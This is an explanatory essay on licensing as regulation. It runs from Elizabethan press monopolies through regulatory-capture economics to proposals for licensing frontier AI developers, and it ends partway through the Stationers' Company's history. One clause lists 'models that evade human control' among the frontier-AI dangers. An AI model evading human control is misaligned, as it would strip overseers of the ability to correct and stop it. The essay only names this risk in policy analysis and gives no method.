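# Licensing and incumbents: the press, broadcasting, the professions and frontier AI

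## What is a licence, and how does it differ from other rules?

A licence is permission from an authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license doctors, banks, airlines, broadcasters and nuclear reactors, and since 2023 American senators, researchers and AI companies have proposed licensing the developers of the most capable AI systems. The usual argument for licensing is that an official who can refuse permission beforehand can keep out people and products that would do harm. The same official can also keep out competitors, which helps to explain why firms already in a market have often asked for licensing.

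An early case comes from the London book trade. Queen Elizabeth I had granted a few favoured subjects the sole right to print particular kinds of book, such as law books and prayer books, and poorer printers were challenging those grants. On 4 May 1586 the privileged printers defended their grants to the Privy Council, the queen's advisers. They warned that heresy, treason and sedition would spread if every man could print, but not if "onlie knowne men" did, by which they meant themselves (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*).

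Arguments about licensing still centre on two claims, that licences screen out danger and that they screen out rivals. Both can be true of the same law, though people tend to treat them as competing accounts. A queen who feared pamphlets and a printer who feared cheaper books could want the same rule and both get what they wanted. Evidence that established firms lobbied for a licence therefore doesn't settle whether it protects the public, and a licence that does protect the public may still shut out more competitors than it needs to.

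### What the state can do, and when

Suppose a firm has developed a new weedkiller that might sicken people who live near the fields where farmers use it. The kind of rule that applies determines what the state can do about it and when.

| Rule | What the firm must do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Nothing before the sale | Once someone falls ill, a court can make the firm pay damages |
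| Disclosure duty | Tell buyers or the public what it knows, for instance on the label | Punish silence or lies, but not stop the sale of an honestly labelled product |
| Registration | Tell an authority that it sells the product | Keep a list and know whom to call when trouble starts, but not refuse |
| Certification | Nothing, unless it wants the official mark of quality | Withhold the mark, which the firm may lawfully do without |
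| Enforced standard | Meet a safety rule, without asking anyone's leave | Inspect, and fine the firm or halt sales after a breach |
| Licence | Apply, hand over evidence and wait | Refuse before the first sale, attach conditions, withdraw permission later |
| Ban | Give the product up | Punish any sale; no application can change the answer |

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished registration, certification and licensing by what happens to someone who lacks the credential. Under registration, the registrar must accept anyone who gives a name. Accounting was an example of certification in most American states at the time, because anyone could work as an accountant but only people who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, someone who practises without the required licence risks a fine or jail. The US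 Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise distinguishes licences from certifications by whether the law requires workers to have them.

Disclosure and registration both require a firm to hand over information, and differ mostly in who receives it. Disclosure is meant to inform the public, while registration is meant to inform the government (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). For example, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registry for advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, which safety tests they ran and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to pass any test.

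An enforced standard and a licence can rest on the same safety rule, but they apply it at different times. A weedkiller subject only to a standard can be sold while an inspector gathers evidence, whereas one that needs a licence can't be sold until an official approves it. Delay therefore exposes the public to risk under a standard and holds up the manufacturer under a licence. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which covers services, remains in force. Its section on *Authorisations* lets a member state demand prior permission only if, among other things, a later inspection would come "too late to be genuinely effective". The directive doesn't cover goods, but the same reasoning would fit a weedkiller that makes people ill ten years later. Under the same section, an application normally counts as approved if officials miss the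 deadline for replying, unless the state can justify another arrangement. A slow office then reduces the public's protection instead of delaying the applicant.

### Why the name of a rule is a poor guide

Laws do not use the words "licence", "registration" and "certificate" consistently. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but, as Guha and colleagues point out, it weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it, so a weedkiller firm would in effect need a licence. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives a similar example from nursing homes, where a "certified nurse aide" may not provide certain care without the certificate, which makes it a licence. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how American agencies act, defines "license" to include certificates, registrations and any "other form of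 permission".

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016) offers a better test. A rule is a permit, whatever it is called, if through it an agency uses its discretion to allow something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The paper also places permits on a spectrum between exemption and outright prohibition. General permits are near the exemption end and make a whole class of activity lawful until the agency withdraws its approval. Specific permits are near the prohibition end and require each applicant to wait for a decision.

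Some rules fall between the types on that spectrum. Hadfield would require commercial buyers to check that an AI model has a valid registration, so that officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration, which she calls an "off-switch". Officials could not block a model in advance but could stop its use later, which brings the scheme close to a general permit. Guha and colleagues observe that a disclosure duty works like a licence or a ban if complying is expensive enough. A certificate also becomes a licence for any work reserved for its holders, and Friedman noted that many states were reserving more and more accounting work for certified accountants.

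Government review before release is not always licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to strengthen American defences against AI-enabled threats. The order provides for testing of advanced models before release, but a developer who declines the tests may still release the model. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

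### What a licence can attach to

A medical licence attaches to a person, a banking licence to a firm, and a vaccine licence to a product. To license a vaccine in the United States, the maker sends the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies and a draft label, then waits for the agency to review them and sometimes to inspect the factory. Equipment can also need permission. In the United States, an experimental aircraft must have a special certificate before anyone may fly it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites this requirement as a precedent for controlling a technology while it is still in development. Some markets have a fixed number of licences, so an applicant needs a vacancy as well as a good record.

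Whether a licence attaches to the firm or to the product determines how often the firm must apply. A firm that holds a licence in its own right can bring out a second weedkiller without returning to the authority. If the licence attaches to the product, the firm must apply again, and officials must also decide whether a change of recipe makes a new product. Product licensing is awkward for software because, as Guha and colleagues stress, AI developers update their systems often and an update can change a system's behaviour and its risks. Licensing the firm avoids the repeated paperwork but provides little information about any particular product.

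Proposals for licensing AI cover most of these objects. Guha and colleagues report that a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant platform companies to hold an operating licence, that Microsoft suggested licences for both large models and the data centres that host them, and that some organisations have called for professional licences for people who work in machine learning. A release approval is a licence for a single AI model that the developer must obtain before releasing it. Mark and Scher (2025) discuss such schemes as "model licensing" in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. Anderljung and colleagues would consider a further licence for development, because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its owner could use it internally, before its release.

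### Standards, caps and the firms already there

An open standard gives a licence to everyone who meets the conditions, while a numerical cap limits how many licences are issued. If there are ten places, an eleventh weedkiller maker is refused however safe its product is. A cap clearly makes sense when the number of users is itself the problem, as when stations crowd a limited set of radio frequencies or factories share a river. When the harm comes from the quality of each product, a cap is harder to defend on safety grounds. The best remaining argument is that officials can watch ten firms more easily than a thousand, which is roughly what the petitioners of 1586 were offering.

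Under the European rules on *Authorisations*, an authority that applies a standard must grant permission as soon as it finds that an applicant meets the conditions, and the permission normally has no end date. If scarce natural resources or technical capacity limit the number of places, the authority must instead run an impartial selection, grant the places for a limited time, and give the previous holder no advantage in the next round.

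That last requirement protects newcomers against incumbents. An incumbent is a firm or person already established in a market when a rule is made. An entry barrier is a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than incumbents. If the tests and legal fees for a weedkiller licence come to £1 million, a large firm that will sell ten million bottles can recover the money at 10p a bottle, while a newcomer that expects to sell 100,000 needs £10 from each. Biber and Ruhl say that fixed permitting costs burden small applicants most, and that renewal is easier than a first application because the holder has already gathered the information and learned the procedure.

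The same worry appears throughout the writing on AI. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval before release far more easily than startups can. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could consolidate power among a few wealthy companies. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for AI companies, see a case for licensing, but they accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents and want its designers to counteract this. These are predictions, since the United States has not licensed this market, and they do not show how large the effect would be.

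Barriers matter to incumbents because they can produce rent, which economists define as income above what a competitive market would pay. In a competitive market, a bottle of weedkiller might sell for £8, enough to cover costs and an ordinary profit. If only ten licence holders may sell it, and they can therefore charge £11, then £3 of each sale is rent.

A new licensing law also has to deal with those already in business. Grandfathering gives them licences without the test that newcomers must pass. The argument for it is fairness, since they invested under the old rules, but it exempts people or products that may never have faced a test. The Star Chamber, a royal court, issued a decree with a similar effect seven weeks after the printers' petition. According to Deazley, every owner had to register his press, and presses less than six months old had to stand idle until the "excessiue multitude"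 of printers had shrunk to a number that the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought right. The decree put no such halt on older presses.

### Frontier models and the meaning of danger

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anderljung and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers train a model by having computers process vast amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, known as parameters or weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the total calculation this takes. Many proposals use it to decide which models a rule should cover because it is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a proxy, since better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute. An open-weight model is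 one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama. A company that loses its licence can switch off a model kept on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of private machines, so approval to publish them is very hard to reverse.

Officials have feared different dangers in different licensed fields. They feared sedition and heresy from the Elizabethan press, interference between early American radio stations on the same frequency, and incompetence in medicine. The National Governors Association traces state licensing of health workers to an 1889 ruling in which the US Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to require physicians to hold a licence. For frontier AI, the dangers that Anderljung and colleagues list include helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, catastrophic cyberattacks and models that evade human control.

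Some of these dangers are easier to test for than others. An engineer can measure a transmitter's frequency, and examiners can at least find out whether a doctor knows anatomy. But whether a pamphlet was seditious depended heavily on who was reading it, and the readers who could refuse a licence were the government's own bishops.

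## Why would established firms ask to be licensed?

Some firms that already trade without a licence ask for licensing, even though it brings fees, paperwork and delay, and gives an official the power to close the business. The best-known explanation comes from public choice, the economic study of politics that assumes voters, firms and officials pursue their own interests.

In the classic text, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Most economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. Later writers call Stigler's idea regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in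 the article.

### What an industry can get from the state

Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. Cash has the drawback of attracting new firms that want a share. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery.

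Control over entry avoids that problem. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new long-distance carrier start since its creation in 1938. He proposed as a general rule that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

Keeping newcomers out does not guarantee rent, however. As Stigler noted, a licensed trucking firm can add trucks under its existing licence, so competition among licensed truckers can still lower prices unless the state also fixes them. Limiting the number of dentists restricts supply more, because each dentist can work only so many hours a day.

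The biggest incumbents do not always gain the most. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and Stigler found that the oil import quotas reflected this. The smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

### Why the buyers don't stop it

The $5 billion a year came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, and nobody could vote on it separately, because voters choose one representative to decide hundreds of questions. But a refiner with millions at stake had good reason to learn the details and hire a lobbyist. In Stigler's account, politicians need votes and money to stay in office, and if they refuse favours to ten large industries, those industries will work to elect someone more obliging.

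Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group can be harder to organise than a small one. Everyone in a group gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. In a group of five large firms, one firm's share of the gain may cover the whole cost of lobbying, but one shopper among millions would gain far too little to cover it.

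Occupations face the same difficulty, because a barber who gave nothing to the campaign for a licensing law still benefits from the law. Stigler therefore expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members, and so more votes, and where more of them lived in cities, and so were easier to organise. He tested this on 11 occupations, using the year in which each state first regulated entry. The statistically significant results were all in the direction he predicted, but more than half of his estimates were not significant, and size and urbanisation together never explained more than a third of the variation in dates. He called the results "not robust". Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' account of capture the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and its evidence.

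In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman explained why a regulated industry usually gets less than a full monopoly would. In his model, a politician wins support from producers when profits rise and loses it from consumers when prices rise, and so raises the price only until a further increase would lose more support than it gains. That price is below the one that would maximise the industry's profit, because profit barely changes near its peak. Suppose that weedkiller costs £8 a bottle to make, and that a legal cartel could sell 4 million bottles at £12 or 4.5 million at £11.50. Its profit would be £16 million at the higher price and £15.75 million at the lower one. The politician can win goodwill from consumers by choosing the lower price, which costs the cartel only £250,000 and saves the people who would have paid £12 a total of £2 million.

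### How a costly rule can raise a firm's profit

Some firms support rules that cost them money. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can gain from a burden that falls harder on its competitors.

Suppose people buy ten million bottles of weedkiller a year. One large maker, whose factory is full, sells half of them, and each costs it £6 to make. Dozens of small makers sell the rest, at a cost of £8 each. Any of the small makers could expand at that cost, so competition among them holds the price at £8. A new rule then requires a safety test on every batch. The test adds 20p to the cost of each bottle for the large maker, because its batches are huge, and £1 for the small makers.

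| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small makers' cost per bottle, which sets the price | £8.00 | £9.00 |
| Large maker's cost per bottle | £6.00 | £6.20 |
| Large maker's profit per bottle | £2.00 | £2.80 |
| Large maker's yearly profit on 5 million bottles | £10 million | £14 million |

The large maker spends £1 million a year on testing and still ends up £4 million better off. If customers buy as many bottles as before, they pay £10 million more, of which £6 million covers every maker's tests and the other £4 million is the large maker's gain.

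The gain depends on the price rising by more than the large firm's own average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model, if the large firm keeps its output steady, then

price rise = c ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)).

Here c is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and m is the large firm's share of the market. When the price rises by one per cent, buyers cut their purchases by d per cent and small firms raise their output by s per cent. In the table s is unlimited, so the price rises by the full £1. If d were 1 and s were 4, the price would rise by about 67p, still far more than the large maker's extra cost of 20p. But if buyers would switch to hoes rather than pay any more, the price could not rise at all, and the large maker would lose money from the licensing it had lobbied for.

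Salop and Scheffman, writing about competition law, cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of *Pennington*, an American lawsuit involving an industry-wide wage agreement. The agreement raised costs for the large mechanised firms that signed it, but raised them more for small competitors that relied on labour.

Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory deals with costs that rise with output, such as wages or batch tests. But a licence application costs the same however much the firm later sells, so it doesn't make each extra unit more expensive to produce. It helps the incumbent only if some small firms give up or never start. Evidence on entry therefore matters more for judging a licence than evidence on what licence holders spend.

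### The moral case and its paying supporters

In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, an American government body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them. Supporting such rules was a better strategy for firms than campaigning openly for higher prices, which would have won little support.

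Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Yandle thought that such campaigns succeed most often when the "solution" to a widely shared public concern also moves money to an organised group. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. The London printers of 1586 did not need a separate group to supply that reason, because they made the case against heresy themselves.

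Whether the Baptists are right about drinking is a separate question. The bootleggers' influence is more likely to appear in the details of the law. A law that shut the bars but left illegal sellers alone would deserve suspicion, because someone who simply wanted less drinking would also want the police to pursue bootleggers.

### What the contest costs

By the 1960s economists had measured the harm from monopoly and found surprisingly little. Two American estimates put it at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. These studies counted the purchases that high prices discouraged, but treated the extra money buyers paid to monopolists as a transfer rather than a loss. Gordon Tullock objected in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that firms spend real resources to obtain such transfers.

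In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it spent $99 on driving out its rivals. The firm would spend the $99 and report a profit of $1, even though its customers had paid the full $100. When the $99 pays for lawyers and lobbyists, society also loses whatever else those people could have done. Consumers may spend money to resist, which adds to the waste. Anne Krueger named this kind of effort rent-seeking in 1974. A licence may therefore create a rent even when its holders earn modest profits, because they may have spent the rent on winning it.

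Politicians can also start the bargaining. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, imagines Congress considering a $1 tax on each six-pack of beer. The tax would cut brewers' returns on breweries they have already built, so they would pay politicians up to that loss to drop the idea. McChesney calls this rent extraction. It makes campaign donations hard to interpret, because a donor may have been seeking a favour or trying to avert a threat. Similarly, a firm that publicly welcomes licensing may be hoping to avoid a ban, and might prefer no rule at all.

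### When support for a rule is not capture

Established firms also have a respectable commercial reason to want licensing. Suppose one careless maker's weedkiller poisons a village. Shoppers who can't tell one brand from another stop buying all of them, and parliament considers a ban. The accident is an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, and it hurts the careful makers too. They could reasonably want a licence that the careless firm would fail to get, even if licensing never raised the price of weedkiller. But their interest matches the public's only up to a point, since a test stricter than safety requires would also keep out careful newcomers.

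According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman points out that requiring American drug makers to prove their products safe and effective may protect the public but also favours large firms. Established firms can afford to meet the requirement far more easily than small innovators can.

Stigler thought that one could infer the purpose of a law from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference, because almost every regulation makes somebody richer and a search for winners will always find some. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

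- set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry sought the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Much familiar evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the railways' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and does not show what the commission went on to do.

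They accept that by requiring proof of intent they will miss some cases, most likely those involving firms that lobby in private and keep no letters. They think false accusations are currently the more common error.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Under weak capture, the industry has made the rule worse, but the public still gains from it. In the weedkiller example, a fairer test that cost every maker 60p a bottle would raise the price by 60p, cost buyers £6 million and leave the large maker's profit unchanged. The version in the table costs buyers £10 million. Suppose the large maker lobbied for that version and both designs prevent the same illness. If preventing the illness is worth £30 million a year, buyers and neighbours together still gain £20 million, so the capture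 is weak. If it is worth £8 million, they lose £2 million under the large maker's version but would have gained £2 million under the fairer one, so the capture is strong.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, after reviewing mostly American agencies, Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Their high standard of proof must explain some of that rarity. They think industries now press for weaker rules more often than for barriers against newcomers, which makes a firm that asks for licensing somewhat unusual.

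### Four signs to look for

Historical records seldom show intent directly, but they usually allow four checks. One is who drafted the rule. A clause that passes from an industry's petition into the law is much better evidence of influence than a speech in favour of regulation. But officials in technical fields often need the industry's knowledge, and Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that this can make decisions appear to favour an industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest. The strongest evidence of influence is therefore a clause that helps incumbents and does nothing for safety.

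Another check is whether the rules exempted incumbents, since grandfathering can leave a dangerous product on the market. When the federal government began licensing truckers in the 1930s, existing operators could claim grandfather rights. Such claims made up about 98 per cent of the roughly 84,000 applications made by October 1936, according to figures in Stigler's appendix.

It also matters whether entry fell. By about 1970, regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for new trucking certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had long been shrinking while the freight they hauled grew immensely. A fall in entry can be good if the firms kept out were the dangerous ones, so where records allow, one should compare the safety of the firms officials refused with that of the firms they admitted.

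The last check is whether the harm that justified the licence fell faster than it had been falling before, or faster than it fell in places without a licence. If entry dropped but the harm did not, the public lost competition and got nothing in return. If both dropped, a milder rule might still have reduced the harm as much while letting more firms in.

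## When should a licence make people safer?

Economists have also argued that licensing can benefit the public when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones.

### Buyers who can't judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can destroy a market. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price reflects the average quality of the cars on sale, so it is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

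Akerlof's figures, converted into pounds, show how buyers' ignorance of quality can stop all trade. Suppose 900 owners have cars worth between nothing and £2,000 to them, spread evenly across that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone knew the quality of every car, all 900 could change hands, for a total gain of £450,000. But suppose buyers can't tell the quality, and the price is £1,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than £1,000 will offer them. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners, and so £750 to a buyer, who won't pay £1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

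Akerlof listed several remedies. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed buyers retaliate, and licences, such as those for doctors, lawyers and barbers, reduce uncertainty about quality. He also warned that private institutions that arise to solve the problem can concentrate power.

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland analysed licensing as a remedy and found that a minimum standard is not generally the ideal solution but does raise welfare in a number of cases. For example, suppose inspectors in the car market forbid the sale of any car worth less than £667 to its owner. The owners of all 600 legal cars are willing to sell at £2,000, and buyers will pay that because the cars are worth £2,000 to them on average. The average value to owners is £1,333, so the total gain is £400,000. That is most of what full information would have achieved, although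 buyers still can't tell one legal car from another.

According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the case for a minimum standard in Leland's model is strongest where buyers care a great deal about quality, where a higher price hardly reduces how much they buy, and where better quality costs little to supply.

Leland also found that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. The car owners illustrate one reason. If they raise the minimum to £1,000, the average legal car is worth £2,250 to a buyer, and the price can rise by £250, which leaves every owner who still qualifies better off. But the stricter rule shuts out another 150 cars that buyers wanted, and the total gain falls to £337,500.

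Michael Metzger replied to Leland in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that the lemons problem is general but denied that it justifies a licence by itself. In Leland's model, the best sellers have the best alternatives elsewhere, so a low price drives them out first. Metzger found that if the best sellers instead give up the least by staying, licensing is no longer certain to help.

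### Training that customers can't see

A licence can also change how its holders work. Carl Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated licensing as a rule that requires professionals to invest in a minimum amount of training. A customer can't watch all of an electrician's work behind a wall, so the electrician may be tempted to skimp, a problem economists call moral hazard. Training reduces the temptation by making good work easier to do.

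Customers who value quality highly tend to gain from licensing. Those who would have accepted a rougher job at a lower price tend to lose, because the law has removed that choice. In Shapiro's model, the gains can exceed the losses if customers can't observe how much training a professional has. If they can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, since customers who wanted a well-trained electrician could already choose one.

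These models allow either result. For American occupations that some states license and others don't, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that licensing reduces the total value that workers and consumers get from the occupation by an average of 12 per cent.

### Would a certificate be enough?

Friedman objected that if buyers lack information, a certificate can supply it without banning anyone from working. If customers knowingly choose an uncertified plumber, he wrote, "that is our business". He thought private bodies could often issue the certificates, as *Good Housekeeping* did with its seal for household goods. He accepted that they might certify too little, because a certifier who sells information to one customer can't easily stop that customer from passing it on.

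Certification also limits how much practitioners can raise their prices by restricting entry. If certified plumbers make their test needlessly hard, their numbers fall and their prices rise, until customers turn to uncertified plumbers. Customers don't have that alternative under a licensing law, because it bans unlicensed plumbers from working.

Friedman thought licensing could even lower the quality of the care people receive. If a strict test leaves too few doctors, some patients will go to untrained healers or get no treatment. The average quality of licensed doctors is then a poor measure of the care the whole population receives, and Friedman compared relying on it to judging a medical treatment only by the patients who survive.

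Shapiro argues that certification may lead professionals to train more than their work requires in order to impress customers, and that this waste can make certification worse than licensing or no rule at all.

Bystanders are a more serious problem for Friedman's argument, as he recognised. He gave the example of an incompetent physician whose treatment of one patient starts an epidemic. The other victims never chose that physician, so a certificate would not have protected them. Likewise, a farmer may know that a weedkiller has failed its safety test and buy it anyway because it is cheap, and the people who live beside the field then breathe it in. With some AI dangers, informing the buyer could make things worse, because someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would look for a model that had failed a safety test.

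### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Bystanders can sue, and a firm that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four considerations that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

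Suppose a weedkiller factory has a 1 in 100 chance of a leak that would do £1 billion of damage. Equipment costing £2 million would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, preventing £9 million of damage on average, so it is well worth buying. But if the firm owns only £20 million, no court can make it pay more than that. Left to itself, the firm won't buy the equipment, because doing so would reduce the damages it can expect to pay by just £180,000, or by £90,000 if there is only an even chance that the victims will trace the poison and sue.

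Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed this mathematically. A firm that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Here x is the firm's spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the value of the firm's assets. If sued, the firm would pay the smaller of h and y. Society would want to minimise x + p(x) × h. The firm is sure to choose the right amount of care only if victims always sue and its assets cover the harm.

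The gap is much wider for catastrophic risks. If the leak would do £100 billion of damage, the same equipment prevents £900 million on average but still saves the firm only £180,000. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, greater harm gives the firm no more reason to be careful. A richer firm would be more careful, but its assets are limited too, and compulsory insurance pays only up to the value of the policy.

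Shavell's argument supports safety rules in general, including enforced standards. His model assumes that firms obey the standard before they start operating. In practice, a firm that can't pay £100 billion in damages can't pay a fine of that size either. The threat of punishment is therefore weak, which makes it more valuable to check firms in advance, as a licence does.

Regulators in this model know the average danger but can't tell which firms are more dangerous, so they set one standard for everyone. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each firm acts on what it knows about its own risks. Regulation therefore does best when firms pose similar risks, or when victims seldom sue and firms can't pay damages. In an extension of the model, officials can also correct firms that underestimate a common hazard.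 For instance, a health agency might have records of illness around fifty factories when each owner knows only about their own.

Shavell concluded that it is usually best to combine a safety standard with liability. The standard sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Regulators can then set the standard lower than they would if nobody could sue, which should also make it easier for new firms to enter. But if firms could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, lawsuits would add nothing, and the standard would have to be as high as it would be without liability.

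### How accurate must the test be?

A licensing official will sometimes be wrong about an applicant. Suppose 100 firms apply to make weedkiller, and five of them would poison people. Refusing a safe firm costs the public £1 million through the loss of competition and useful products. The official can use one of two tests, each of which refuses 19 of the 95 safe firms. The good test stops four of the five dangerous firms, while the poor test stops only one.

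| Harm done by each dangerous firm that operates | Free entry | Licence with the good test | Licence with the poor test | Ban on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 million | £20 million | £23 million | £35 million | £95 million |
| £10 million | £50 million | £29 million | £59 million | £95 million |
| £100 million | £500 million | £119 million | £419 million | £95 million |

When each dangerous firm would do £10 million of harm, licensing with the good test costs the public £21 million less than free entry, and licensing with the poor test costs £9 million more. In general, a licence beats free entry when

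harm per dangerous firm > cost per wrongful refusal × (safe firms refused ÷ dangerous firms stopped).

The threshold is £4.75 million (£1 million × 19 ÷ 4) for the good test and £19 million for the poor test. The formula also gives the accuracy needed for a given harm. If each dangerous firm causes £10 million of harm and the test wrongly refuses 19 firms, it must stop at least two of the five dangerous firms.

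In the bottom row of the table, where each dangerous firm does £100 million of harm, the good test is far better than free entry but worse than a ban, because the one dangerous firm it misses does more damage than the 76 safe firms it admits are worth. The good test is the cheapest option only when the harm per dangerous firm is between £4.75 million and £76 million. Greater potential harm therefore strengthens the case for controlling entry, but it also means that a licence needs a more accurate test to be better than a ban.

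The poor test is never the cheapest option. It refuses one in five safe firms and one in five dangerous ones, so it does no better than refusing firms at random. Free entry is cheaper if each dangerous firm does less than £19 million of harm, and a ban is cheaper if each does more.

The threshold also depends on other assumptions. If only one applicant in 100 were dangerous, the threshold for the good test, with the same error rates, would rise from £4.75 million to about £25 million. If each test cost £100,000 to run, the original threshold would rise to £7.25 million. If two of the four dangerous firms that the good test stops carried on illegally, the original threshold would double to £9.5 million. For frontier AI, all these numbers are uncertain, including the accuracy of the tests.

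An industry that writes its own test has little reason to reduce the 19 wrongful refusals, since each one removes a competitor.

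## Who asked for press licensing in England, and what did it do?

For most of the period between 1557 and 1695, English law required a printer to have permission to run a press and separate permission for each text. The Crown hoped these rules would keep heresy and sedition out of print. The Stationers' Company, the guild of London's booksellers, bookbinders and printers, wanted control over presses mainly to keep out competitors, and it gained much of that control by offering to help the Crown.

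### How a guild obtained a monopoly

The City of London recognised the stationers' guild in 1403, seventy-three years before William Caxton brought the printing press to England. Foreigners made up about two-thirds of the early printing trade. Parliament at first welcomed them, but in 1534 it banned people from buying books retail from foreigners or buying books bound abroad. The historian Cyprian Blagden suggested that the guild had asked for this Act. Harvey adds that the Crown had its own motive, because it could more easily control what was printed if the printers were the king's subjects.

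Henry VIII began requiring a royal licence for books in 1538 but gave the guild no part in the system. In 1542 the guild drafted a charter for itself. An assembly of clergy debated the draft and referred it to the king, but the guild failed to get the charter because the powers it sought were too wide, according to *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020).

The Company's position improved when the Catholic Mary I succeeded her Protestant brother in 1553. Peter Blayney's *The Stationers' Company and the Printers of London, 1501–1557* (2013) counts 21 printing houses in England in 1549, of which Stationers owned seven. By the end of August 1553 there were nine, and Stationers owned seven of them. Mary had driven out printers who had prospered under the Protestant regime. The Company then tried again for a charter and succeeded.

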